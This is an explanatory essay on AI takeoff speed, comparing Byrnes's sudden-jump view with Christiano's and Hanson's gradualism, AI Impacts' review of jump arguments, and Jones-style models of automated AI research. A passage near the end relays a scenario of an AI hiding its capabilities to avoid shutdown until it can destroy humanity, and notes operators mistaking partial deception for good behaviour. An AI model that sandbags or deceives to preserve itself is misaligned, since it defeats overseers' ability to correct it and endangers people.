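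Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and he points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what a cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that important discoveries about learning remain. A person can learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be as flexible.

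Byrnes expects a sudden jump because he thinks brain-like AI would become useful only late in its development. LLMs became capable quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It would attract little attention or money until it could do things that LLMs can't, and by then nearly all of the work would be done. Byrnes thinks that a method that could reach human-level understanding could go well past it with a little more engineering and training.

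Byrnes puts the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, and the remaining time at two years or less. At the short end, a single training run could take the method from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence. The AI might later improve itself, but most of the jump would already have happened. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, takeoff is fast in *AI 2027* because the effort going into AI grows even faster than the difficulty of improving it. In Byrnes's account, improvement becomes easy once researchers have the right method, so takeoff is fast even if they put in no more effort than before.

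If such a method existed, one might expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom come from a breakthrough that someone could have made many years earlier. He offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. These show that people can overlook a good idea, but far fewer people were looking for them than are looking for better AI. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is more relevant, because mathematicians have failed to prove it despite the prospect of fame and a $1 million prize, and the proof could still be short.

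Commenters on the post raised a stronger objection. One argued that developers would first get a weak version of the new method, combine it with LLMs and run it on enormous clusters of chips. The commenter expected someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, twenty separate innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation should have been useful by itself. Researchers who found only some of them might get an AGI that was very expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled person.

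Byrnes replied that partial versions would go unnoticed, because the method needs all its essential parts before it can do anything LLMs can't. A third commenter compared this with building a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that worked, but someone copying it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes also asks anyone who expects a smooth takeoff what would let the new method do impressive things but still keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that would. The first commenter answered that an early version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computing power as the human brain to match top experts, and that closing that gap could take a long time.

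Both sides can find support in Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best human. That looks much like the jump Byrnes describes. But the first commenter warned that comparisons within one run can make progress look faster than it is. He or she estimated that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Go programs had also taken many years to pass through the human range.

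Byrnes compared LLMs to the older Go programs and his new method to AlphaGo, but the commenter argued that this comparison works against him. If it holds, LLMs will do a large share of human work first, and the new method will then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That could still be a jump in ability, but the world wouldn't be unprepared for it.

Byrnes doubts that a few intermediate stages would change the outcome much. Even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years before a superintelligence appears, he thinks the superintelligence could still outbid or crush all of them. He also thinks that if the climb to superintelligence were divided into three or five stages, at least one would be large enough to have the same result. His argument depends on each stage being a big step up from the one before, which the commenters dispute.

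Byrnes also expects LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of a large acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against this, though it is uncertain. Even if LLMs did find the new method by themselves, he would still be mainly concerned with what happened afterwards. This is consistent, but it would make his scenario a late stage of the takeoff that other forecasters describe, with much more warning beforehand.

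### Computing power waiting for a method

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new method could exploit at once. Byrnes expects a very large one. He guesses that an AGI as capable and as fast as a person could run on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and that a developer could train it on the same hardware. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, his example, took about 2×10²⁵ calculations, so the new method would need about 2×10²². He expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AGIs.

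A commenter roughly estimated that a human brain does 3×10²³ calculations in a lifetime, which is 15 times the previous figure. The commenter estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Even at $200,000, a great many people could afford to try.

Such a method would be far ahead of the trend in AI efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The estimates imply that the computing power needed halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction would take five to seven years. Byrnes's method would achieve it in one step, and for a system much more capable than GPT-4.

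Spare chips can't start such a jump by themselves. If nobody knows how to use them for general intelligence, they can sit in data centres for years without any takeoff. If existing methods could make good use of them, developers would probably be doing so already, as AI Impacts argues. Someone first has to find the method, and the spare chips then affect how far and how fast its consequences spread. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story about an AI that seizes computers across the internet, the extra processors likewise set off a jump only because the AI can already turn computing power into improvements in itself.

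Plentiful hardware could even make a takeoff more gradual. A version of the new method that was a thousand times too inefficient for a gaming card might still run in a large data centre. Developers could then use a crude version well before they had refined it, and its inefficiency would take up much of the spare hardware. Byrnes replies that researchers would fix the worst inefficiencies early, while the method still seemed irrelevant, because nobody waits a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. If they got stuck, he says, they could draw on another overhang, some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

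Byrnes restated his position in a note added to his original post in July 2026. There he also wrote that it is somewhat misleading to describe LLM progress, as many people do, as a long series of small algorithmic improvements that add up to an enormous gain. To the extent that this description is true, he attributes the pattern to LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share.

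Research on the sources of these gains gives him some support. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small-scale experiments explained a gain of less than 10 times. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added another factor of less than 10, for a combined gain of less than 100 times.

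In the paper, MIT FutureTech attributes most of the gains of the last decade to innovations that help more as computing power grows. Some of what looks like a long series of discoveries may therefore be an effect of larger computers. This weakens the argument that any new method must go through years of small refinements.

It also makes a jump by a small group with little hardware less likely. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, someone working with a few graphics cards may never notice them, and the companies with the largest clusters would probably find them first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such innovations can support arguments for or against an explosion driven by better software, depending on the rest of the model. Byrnes can rightly answer that a different learning algorithm needn't behave like an LLM, but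 then the record of LLMs can't show that his method would need so little computing power.

### The world one year before the jump

If reinvestment is the trigger, AI would probably already be helping to improve itself a year before the jump, but its gains would still level off without a steady supply of human work. Developers might have measurements showing k getting close to 1. People outside the company would see a useful AI but could hardly tell how close it was to the jump.

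Yudkowsky's 2021 comments describe a more ordinary-looking world. The economy is still growing at about its usual rate, partly because regulation and reluctance keep useful AI out of much of it. Developers may choose not to show some of their systems, to avoid unwelcome attention. Some existing systems will look like obvious precursors in hindsight. He doesn't expect these to cause the kind of alarm that would lead governments to act well, and he cites the slow response to Covid as a reason. Soares's argument suggests a similar world, in which that year's AIs might also behave well in every test. This would reassure their developers, but it would be little evidence about how the next system would behave.

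Byrnes gives the most detailed picture of the world just before the jump. In his scenario, LLMs are better, cheaper and everywhere, and people take them for granted and complain about them. The new method is about as well known as probabilistic programming was in 2025, with some enthusiasts and a few niche uses, perhaps including a profitable one in robotics. Its developers haven't released it as a general service because training is so cheap that they don't need the revenue, and their engineers would rather spend their time improving it. World output has not doubled over a four-year period, so the takeoff would not count as slow by Christiano's test. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

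Byrnes's picture is hard to check in advance, because the world would look much the same if no such method existed. His premise about LLMs is easier to test. He says, for example, that they will never start a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If an LLM did that, developers would no longer need a new kind of algorithm to get the abilities he thinks require one.

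## The gradualist case: a slightly weaker AI comes first

Byrnes expects a new learning method to go from a curiosity to superintelligence with almost nothing useful in between. Gradualists doubt that such a valuable technology would skip the stage at which it is only fairly good. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known version of their argument, which has four steps:

1. Many people will be trying to make AI as useful as they can, because useful AI is worth a lot of money.
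2. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one.
3. The slightly worse AI would still transform the world. Christiano expects it to bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the better one would.
4. The incredibly intelligent AI therefore arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed, and it has to compete with that weaker AI.

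Few people dispute that a weaker AI comes before a stronger one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that an almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one, but only by an hour. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their Flyer. People disagree about whether the weaker AI does anything useful, and how long the world has it before the stronger one arrives.

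Christiano expects a slightly weaker AI to be useful because developers are always looking for easy gains. They can trade one quality for another, such as by making a system more general but slower. They will choose whatever combination is most useful, and he expects the available combinations to improve a little at a time. A jump would mean that everyone had missed an easy gain. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its chief executive had ignored an obvious source of profit.

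The argument works best in fields where many people are working. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a jump, Christiano replied that too few people had been interested in the problem to fill in the steps that would have made progress smooth. He expects far fewer such jumps once investors put trillions of dollars into AI.

He doesn't assume that today's methods will last. In a later online discussion, he said that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new approach until it has caught up, but in a large field people usually start investing well before then, as they did with digital computers and solar power. They can then track its progress and estimate when it will overtake the old one.

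Whether this answers Byrnes depends on how the field is defined. AI as a whole is crowded, but only a few people may be working on the method that turns out to matter. Investors and rival developers would have to notice that method while it was still weak, but Byrnes thinks there would be nothing for them to notice.

Christiano gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, Astral Codex Ten reports, and in an online comment that used his test of world output, he said about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, largely agreed with him at the time. They put the chance of a four-year doubling coming first at 69%, down about 4% after his debate with Yudkowsky.

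These probabilities are high for something so unusual. Christiano meant his threshold to be faster than any historical precedent, although AI Impacts found possible precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which output estimates are very uncertain. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about which kind of takeoff is more likely, and both think people should prepare for a sudden one.

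### Self-improvement as more of the same research

Christiano applies the same argument to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that improves itself could leave its predecessors far behind. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. On this view, self-improvement is already under way, and it began at the latest when tools such as Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, started saving AI researchers some time.

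In Christiano and Yudkowsky, a transcript of another conversation between the two men, Christiano treats self-improvement, meaning further AI progress without human input, as a measurable task like any other. He expects AI to get better at it continuously. He claims that when AI takes over from human researchers, it will at first improve itself about as fast as they had been improving it. For example, if people were doubling AI's ability every year just before the handover, AI would also need about a year for its first doubling. Later doublings could be faster.

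Handing AI research over from humans to AI need not cause a jump. Suppose each breakthrough takes 1,000 hours of human work, and better AI cuts this to 500 hours, then to 10, and eventually to a few seconds. Removing those last few seconds changes little, because human work had already stopped being the main constraint. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky could deny that research divides up like this, since perhaps no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. But in some laboratories interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for certain problems, which suggests that less ability can be enough for part of the job.

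Yudkowsky's main reply relies on the threshold in his argument about reinvestment, where k equals 1. He says there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001. He thinks mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

Christiano answered in 2022 that k would be above 1 well before takeoff, because people, AI tools and a growing economy already produce improvements that make further improvements possible. AI joins this process instead of starting a separate one, so crossing the threshold wouldn't start anything unusual. This is a good answer as long as AI does roughly the research that people do and other companies can learn from the results. It is weaker if an AI could find improvements that people can't make and rivals can't copy. The AI's own k would then matter, and might pass 1 while everybody else's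 progress continued as before.

Yudkowsky also objects to using human timescales at all. In an argument that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people. If such minds took over improving computer chips, and thinking were the only constraint, a doubling that used to take a year and a half would take about 47 seconds. Christiano could accept this and still expect minds ten times as fast, and then a thousand times as fast, to come first. The example doesn't settle how long each stage would last, which is the question that matters.

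In 2022, Christiano made a prediction that would help decide between the two views. He wrote that when AI is doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. If AI doubled the pace of research but produced little value elsewhere, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI had nearly doubled the company's pace of research by late 2026, so if METR is right, people can already begin to check the prediction.

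### Many parts and much knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson defended a gradual takeoff ten years earlier for a different reason. In his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in Yudkowsky and Hanson, he argued that ability comes from many parts and a large stock of knowledge. People develop these in different places, and each new part makes others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. One of his posts praised Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece.

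If Hanson is right, even a brilliant new AI design would improve only one of the many components that make a system capable. Its developers would get the others fastest by trading with the rest of the economy or copying from it, so a single laboratory would find it very hard to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly simple method could replace most of these accumulated components, partly because the same human brain can learn every science.

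LLMs give each of them some support. They depend on a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But they absorb it through one general training method, and nobody had to enter it piece by piece, as the Cyc project did. Hanson's specific forecast has done worse. He expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but Astral Codex Ten points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

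Hanson did not deny that AI would eventually improve itself very quickly. In a later book, he speculated that within a few years of the first brain copies, other AI systems might double their own productivity in weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen before that and how widely the gains would spread. Christiano doesn't rely on Hanson's account of intelligence. He has said he disagrees with many of its details and that they distract from the simpler point about slightly worse systems. Evidence for a single powerful algorithm would therefore weaken Hanson's argument more than Christiano's.

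### A jump to AGI or a jump from it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, criticised the classic arguments for treating two hypotheses as one, which he calls "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath" in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). Sudden emergence means that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until one is suddenly capable of transforming the world. Explosive aftermath means that once the first highly capable AI exists, AI improves extremely quickly to superintelligence. *Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online wiki Issawiki, describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI".

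An argument for one of these hypotheses may not support the other. Good's argument, for instance, concerns what happens after someone has built an ultraintelligent machine, so it supports only an explosive aftermath. Bostrom's missing-insight scenario mainly supports sudden emergence. Byrnes's method would produce both, since he expects almost no delay between its first impressive results and superintelligence.

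The familiar picture of a takeoff, often called "brain in a box", requires AGI both to arrive suddenly and to improve rapidly afterward. One laboratory produces a human-level system while AI elsewhere can do very little, and that system then improves itself beyond anyone's reach. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), discusses this scenario. If AGI emerges gradually instead, other developers will have systems nearly as good when the rapid improvement begins, and people will have had longer to find out how such systems go wrong.

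Garfinkel thinks gradual emergence would make the aftermath a less urgent concern. How much less urgent it would be depends on the speed of the last stage. Years of experience with weaker AI would help people prepare, but they could still lose control of AI if it then improved far beyond human ability within a few weeks.

### Eleven reasons to expect a jump

Around the time of Christiano's essay, AI Impacts examined eleven reasons to think that AI would leap ahead near AGI. It found none of them convincing, though it didn't consider any decisively refuted. Large jumps in technology appear to be rare, so it asked whether each reason explained why AGI would be an exception.

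If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, researchers might discover it in one step or a few, and each step would be very valuable. The algorithm might be simple because evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly, and because the kinds of thinking needed to play Go might be enough for many other intellectual tasks. AI Impacts points out that if nobody has found the algorithm yet, its discovery might cause a jump. But if deep learning, the method behind current AI, already is the algorithm, then developers mostly need more hardware, and one would ordinarily expect gradual progress.

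AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but jumps have been rare. It would change its view if there were both strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument about the cortex addresses only the first condition.

The first example of a new technology sometimes does surprisingly well on some measure. The first aeroplane, for instance, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that size from albatross-sized machines. AGI might likewise have large effects from the start, especially if a partial version is useless, as half a word processor would be.

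AI Impacts answers that nobody cared about the width of flying machines. A new AGI ability that could revolutionise the economy would also show up in something people had measured before, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. So starting high on a new measure would matter only if it caused a jump on an older and broader one, and AI Impacts knows of no tendency for very important technologies to cause such jumps. It also notes that human general intelligence works well while falling far short of the ideal. It would take the argument more seriously if history showed that technologies that eventually became very valuable tended to start high, or if someone found an important new measure that started high without any jump in broader ones.

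The reply is convincing about measures but less convincing about useless precursors. If an invention does nothing until its last part is in place, as Byrnes expects of his method, even the broader measures would follow their old trend and then change suddenly.

To replace a person in a job, a machine needs to be good enough at every part of it, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car safe enough for every road might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars became common. Similarly, the first AI that can replace people in general might be superhuman in many ways at once.

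AI Impacts gives two replies. First, large jumps are uncommon, even though one kind of process often replaces another and a jump should follow each time if the argument is right. Second, machines usually help people before they replace them. Self-driving cars, for example, won't cause a jump in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find their way. AI Impacts would reconsider if it had overlooked many past jumps of this kind, or if people turned out to be unable to use AI's strengths in the same way.

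It concedes that people cannot borrow every strength an AI has. A computer that reacts very quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. This exception could matter for research. An AI that works a thousand times as fast as its human colleagues gains little from its speed while it has to wait for them to check each step. Research could speed up a great deal at once if a developer suddenly let the AI work alone, but it would speed up gradually if people checked a smaller and smaller share of the steps.

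Among the remaining reasons, two appeal to the evolution of the human brain and another to AlphaZero's ability to learn several games with the same system. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump in that ability, or whether anyone had been working hard to improve it beforehand. If both were true, AI Impacts would consider further jumps around AGI more likely.

Two other arguments concern thresholds where an ability suddenly becomes much more valuable, including the point at which AI overtakes people. A machine slightly better than a person might be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some way that mattered across tasks.

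### Why copying cannot start a jump

AI Impacts thinks that "deployment scaling", the argument that AI could jump ahead suddenly because a trained system is easy to copy, rests on a confusion, because developers could copy the previous system just as easily.

Suppose the old system does 90 units of work on each machine and the new one does 100. On a million machines, total work rises from 90 million units to 100 million, an increase of about 11%, the same as on a single machine. If the old system did only 1 unit, total work would rise a hundredfold, but so would the work of a single machine. Copying makes the effect on the world much larger, but something else would have to explain why the new system is a hundred times better.

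A more elaborate version of the argument concerns the computing power needed to search for an AGI design, to train a system with that design, and to run the trained system. If searching takes far more computing than training, and training far more than running, whoever finds the design will already have enough hardware to train many systems quickly and run vast numbers of them. AI Impacts gives the same reply, because the new systems would replace somewhat worse software on the same machines. But it is less confident here and suspects it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

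One way to test a proposed trigger is to ask whether the slightly worse system had the same advantage. Earlier systems were just as easy to copy, and the same spare chips were available to any that could make good use of them. Christiano reasons this way about self-improvement, arguing that the slightly worse AI was also helping to improve AI.

Feedback is harder to dismiss this way than copying. Copying multiplies the output of the old and new systems by the same number, so the new one stays 11% better. Feedback can widen the gap, because a system that is 11% better at research may build a successor with a lead of more than 11%. A feedback loop can therefore be a trigger if it takes hold quickly. The dispute over k is about whether it would, and showing that AI is easy to copy doesn't help settle that.

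The test also has to compare the new system with older software that does the same job. If only people could do the job before the new system arrived, there would be no such software, and skilled workers can't be copied. Cheap copying could then turn a small advantage over people into an enormous supply of labour. Whether this would be sudden depends on whether slightly worse AI could already do most of the job, which Christiano expects and Yudkowsky doubts.

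### When weaker AI changes little, or nobody sees it

Christiano's argument depends on people using the weaker AI. Yudkowsky expects regulation and reluctance to prevent much of that use. Astral Codex Ten reports his view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The cars may work several years before then, but getting permission to put them on the road could take longer, and a dangerous AI would not need permission.

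Even without such obstacles, the economy could be slow to show the effects. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI output can grow steadily but remain too small to matter to world output until AI is close to transforming the economy. If AI output equals 0.1% of today's economy and triples every year, it reaches only about 8% after four years, but 73% two years later. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives another reason for a lag: he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy.

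These replies weaken Christiano's forecast about world output more than his forecast about AI. A law against self-driving cars doesn't stop a company from using AI in its own laboratory, so its staff and investors would still see the weaker systems improve. Christiano has also offered to make gradualist predictions about other things, including the jobs AI does, how much people pay for it and its test scores. But the public and most governments mainly see what companies deploy, so they could get very little warning even if he were right about the technology.

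Secrecy could reduce that warning further. Christiano accepts that a large private project can look like a sudden jump to outsiders even if the team saw steady progress, as when a team puts twenty person-years of work into a system before announcing it. He thinks this is becoming less common as the field grows, because a given amount of hidden work is a smaller share of the total. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to get money for computers from customers or investors, though this would matter little if training were as cheap as Byrnes expects.

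An AI might also hide its abilities, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 story. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expected people to shut it down once they learned how close it was, its best plan would be to seem less capable for a year. People would see slower progress than there was, followed by a sudden catastrophe.

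Gradualists can answer that weaker AIs would try to deceive people first and do it badly, which would give some warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that such AIs would exist but expects people to misread them. An AI that only partly understood its situation might avoid some of the actions its operators would object to, and the operators would probably mistake this for good behavior.

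## The case for a fast but unbroken acceleration

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up its own development. Other forecasters have since tried to model that process mathematically. They mostly agree with Christiano that AI will improve without a break in the trend, but some of them expect it to go from human level to far beyond it within a year. They expect the automation of AI research to cause this acceleration. Their argument requires each improvement to add enough research capacity to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. It doesn't require anyone to find a missing insight or AI to start thinking in a new way.

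### Research that supplies its own researchers

Several of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols mean:

- A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
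- L is the amount of research labour at work at one time.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is higher, their percentage gains shrink as A rises.

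Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as long as the one before. Jones explained that technology could still grow steadily because the population was growing too, so more and more people were looking for ideas.

AI could supply new researchers much faster than population growth does. If AI can do research as well as people can, the amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

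dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is held fixed, each doubling of A still makes further progress harder by a factor of 1.32. But it also doubles research labour, which makes progress 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. The extra labour more than offsets the extra difficulty, so the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last.

This is a model of efficiency, and Ord prefers to call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". An AI that became a thousand times as efficient could do a thousand times as much of the research it already did, but it might still be unable to do other kinds. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient. He also thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

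### When progress speeds up

Progress accelerates in this model if λ is greater than β. Researchers often compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. When research effort has been growing steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. In the example, r is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 in the same example. Both versions of r are above 1 when λ is greater than β and below 1 when it is smaller. Their values otherwise differ, so someone who compared an r from Ord's paper with one from elsewhere could badly misjudge how strong the feedback is.

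Small differences in β lead to very different futures. The table below assumes that λ is 0.6, that computing power stays fixed, and that the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes three months.

| β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Does the model reach infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% as long | 17 months | Yes, after about 23 months |
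| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 30 months | No |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | About 1.5 times as long | About 30 years | No |

In the first row, the doublings take 3 months, then 2.6, then 2.3 and so on. The first ten take 17 months and the next ten take a little over four. The total never exceeds 3/(1 − 0.87), or about 23 months, however many doublings there are, so the model reaches infinity before the end of the second year.

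Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes A would really become infinite. Forecasters who use these models usually think the equation would stop fitting before then, perhaps after describing a very large rise quite well.

With β at 1.2, each doubling of A makes new ideas 2.3 times as hard to find but the AI workforce only 1.52 times as productive, so the extra labour can't keep up and the acceleration dies out. AI would still improve. If developers doubled their computing power every year, software efficiency in this model would eventually double every year too. But that growth would depend on the supply of chips, and automating research would not produce an explosion through software alone.

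### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can yet measure r for a fully automated research workforce, so forecasters estimate it from what human researchers have achieved. In Jones's model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every 18 months and efficiency doubled every 12, r would be 1.5.

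Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They took rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. They concluded that if r stayed above 1 after AI automated all AI research, the first systems able to do this could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, without additional computing power.

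In their argument, progress would become much faster as soon as AI could do all of the research, because its developer could run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r. If r were 0.5, the feedback would be too weak to sustain the acceleration and each later doubling would take longer, but there could still be a large and alarming burst of progress first.

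Historical growth rates give an estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, but the rate at which doublings shorten depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, and the model would reach infinity in about 45 months instead of 23. Two forecasters who agree completely about the historical record could therefore still disagree by a factor of two about the length of the takeoff.

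The record may also be a poor guide to what happens later, since r could change as AI gets better. Ord shows that you can't infer from returns measured over a limited period whether growth will explode, unless you assume a particular shape for the whole curve. Very strong returns might follow weak ones, or the reverse. He would still count a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. But if the estimate is close to 1, the errors in measuring AI progress are large enough to make the answer very hard to determine.

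### From an equation to a forecast

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model goes well beyond this one equation, with sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, most of them educated guesses. He gave each a range of possible values, simulated many futures and combined the results. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human tasks to AI that can do all of them, with a range of half a year to 16 years.

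The estimate depends heavily on how much better the second AI has to be. Davidson measured this in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As Astral Codex Ten explains, he guessed how much more the second AI would need from rough comparisons between AI systems and between more and less able people. His range ran from 10 times to a billion times as much, with the most likely values around 10,000 times. In his main scenario, the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year for some time before AI does much of the research. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take only four years. So much of his forecast of a short takeoff comes from his guess about the size of the gap, and feedback from AI research shortens the takeoff further.

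Feedback matters more once AI reaches human level. Davidson thought AI would then take 1 to 12 months to become superintelligent. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to increase software research effort more than tenfold.

A rough calculation that Astral Codex Ten quotes shows where so much effort might come from:

1. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
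2. Suppose that the easier ideas have gone by the time human-level AI arrives, and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Training the AI takes so much computing power that a tenth of it, used afterwards to run copies, is enough for 100 million AI researchers.
4. They do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. The original calculation gives the time for the first doubling as about a month.

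This calculation holds only if 100 million researchers working in parallel can make progress 5,000 times as fast as 20,000 can. If λ is 0.6, a workforce 5,000 times as large makes progress only about 166 times as fast, and the first doubling takes more than 14 months. The calculation shows how large the supply of AI labour might be, but its result depends almost entirely on how well that labour can work in parallel.

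Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. He expected investors to start pouring money into AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten in 2023 already considered far too late, and he put AI that can do every human job in 2043. When Astral Codex Ten changed the model's settings, most changes moved the dates but left the explosion in place. It disappeared if additional researchers helped very little, or if AI labour spent nearly all its time waiting for tasks it couldn't speed up. It also disappeared under the model's conservative preset, which makes several assumptions pessimistic at once, even with those two settings back to normal.

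In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled a research workforce of people and AI, in which AI does a larger share of the labour as AI becomes more efficient. Their model is useful for looking for a jump because it covers the period in which people still do most of the work.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) looked beyond software and modelled a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, AI that writes better software might also help design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. They also included an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

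This means software research may not need an r above 1 by itself. In the row of the table where β is 1.2, the feedback is too weak with computing power fixed. But if each doubling of software efficiency also led to a doubling of computing power, through better chips or the revenue to buy them, the AI workforce would quadruple. Its research would become 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as fast, which would exactly offset the growing difficulty. If computing power more than doubled each time, progress would accelerate.

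In one simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI had automated all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, the point at which its equations go to infinity, within six years. They also found that bottleneck tasks needn't prevent this if AI automates tasks fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't predict when any particular event will happen.

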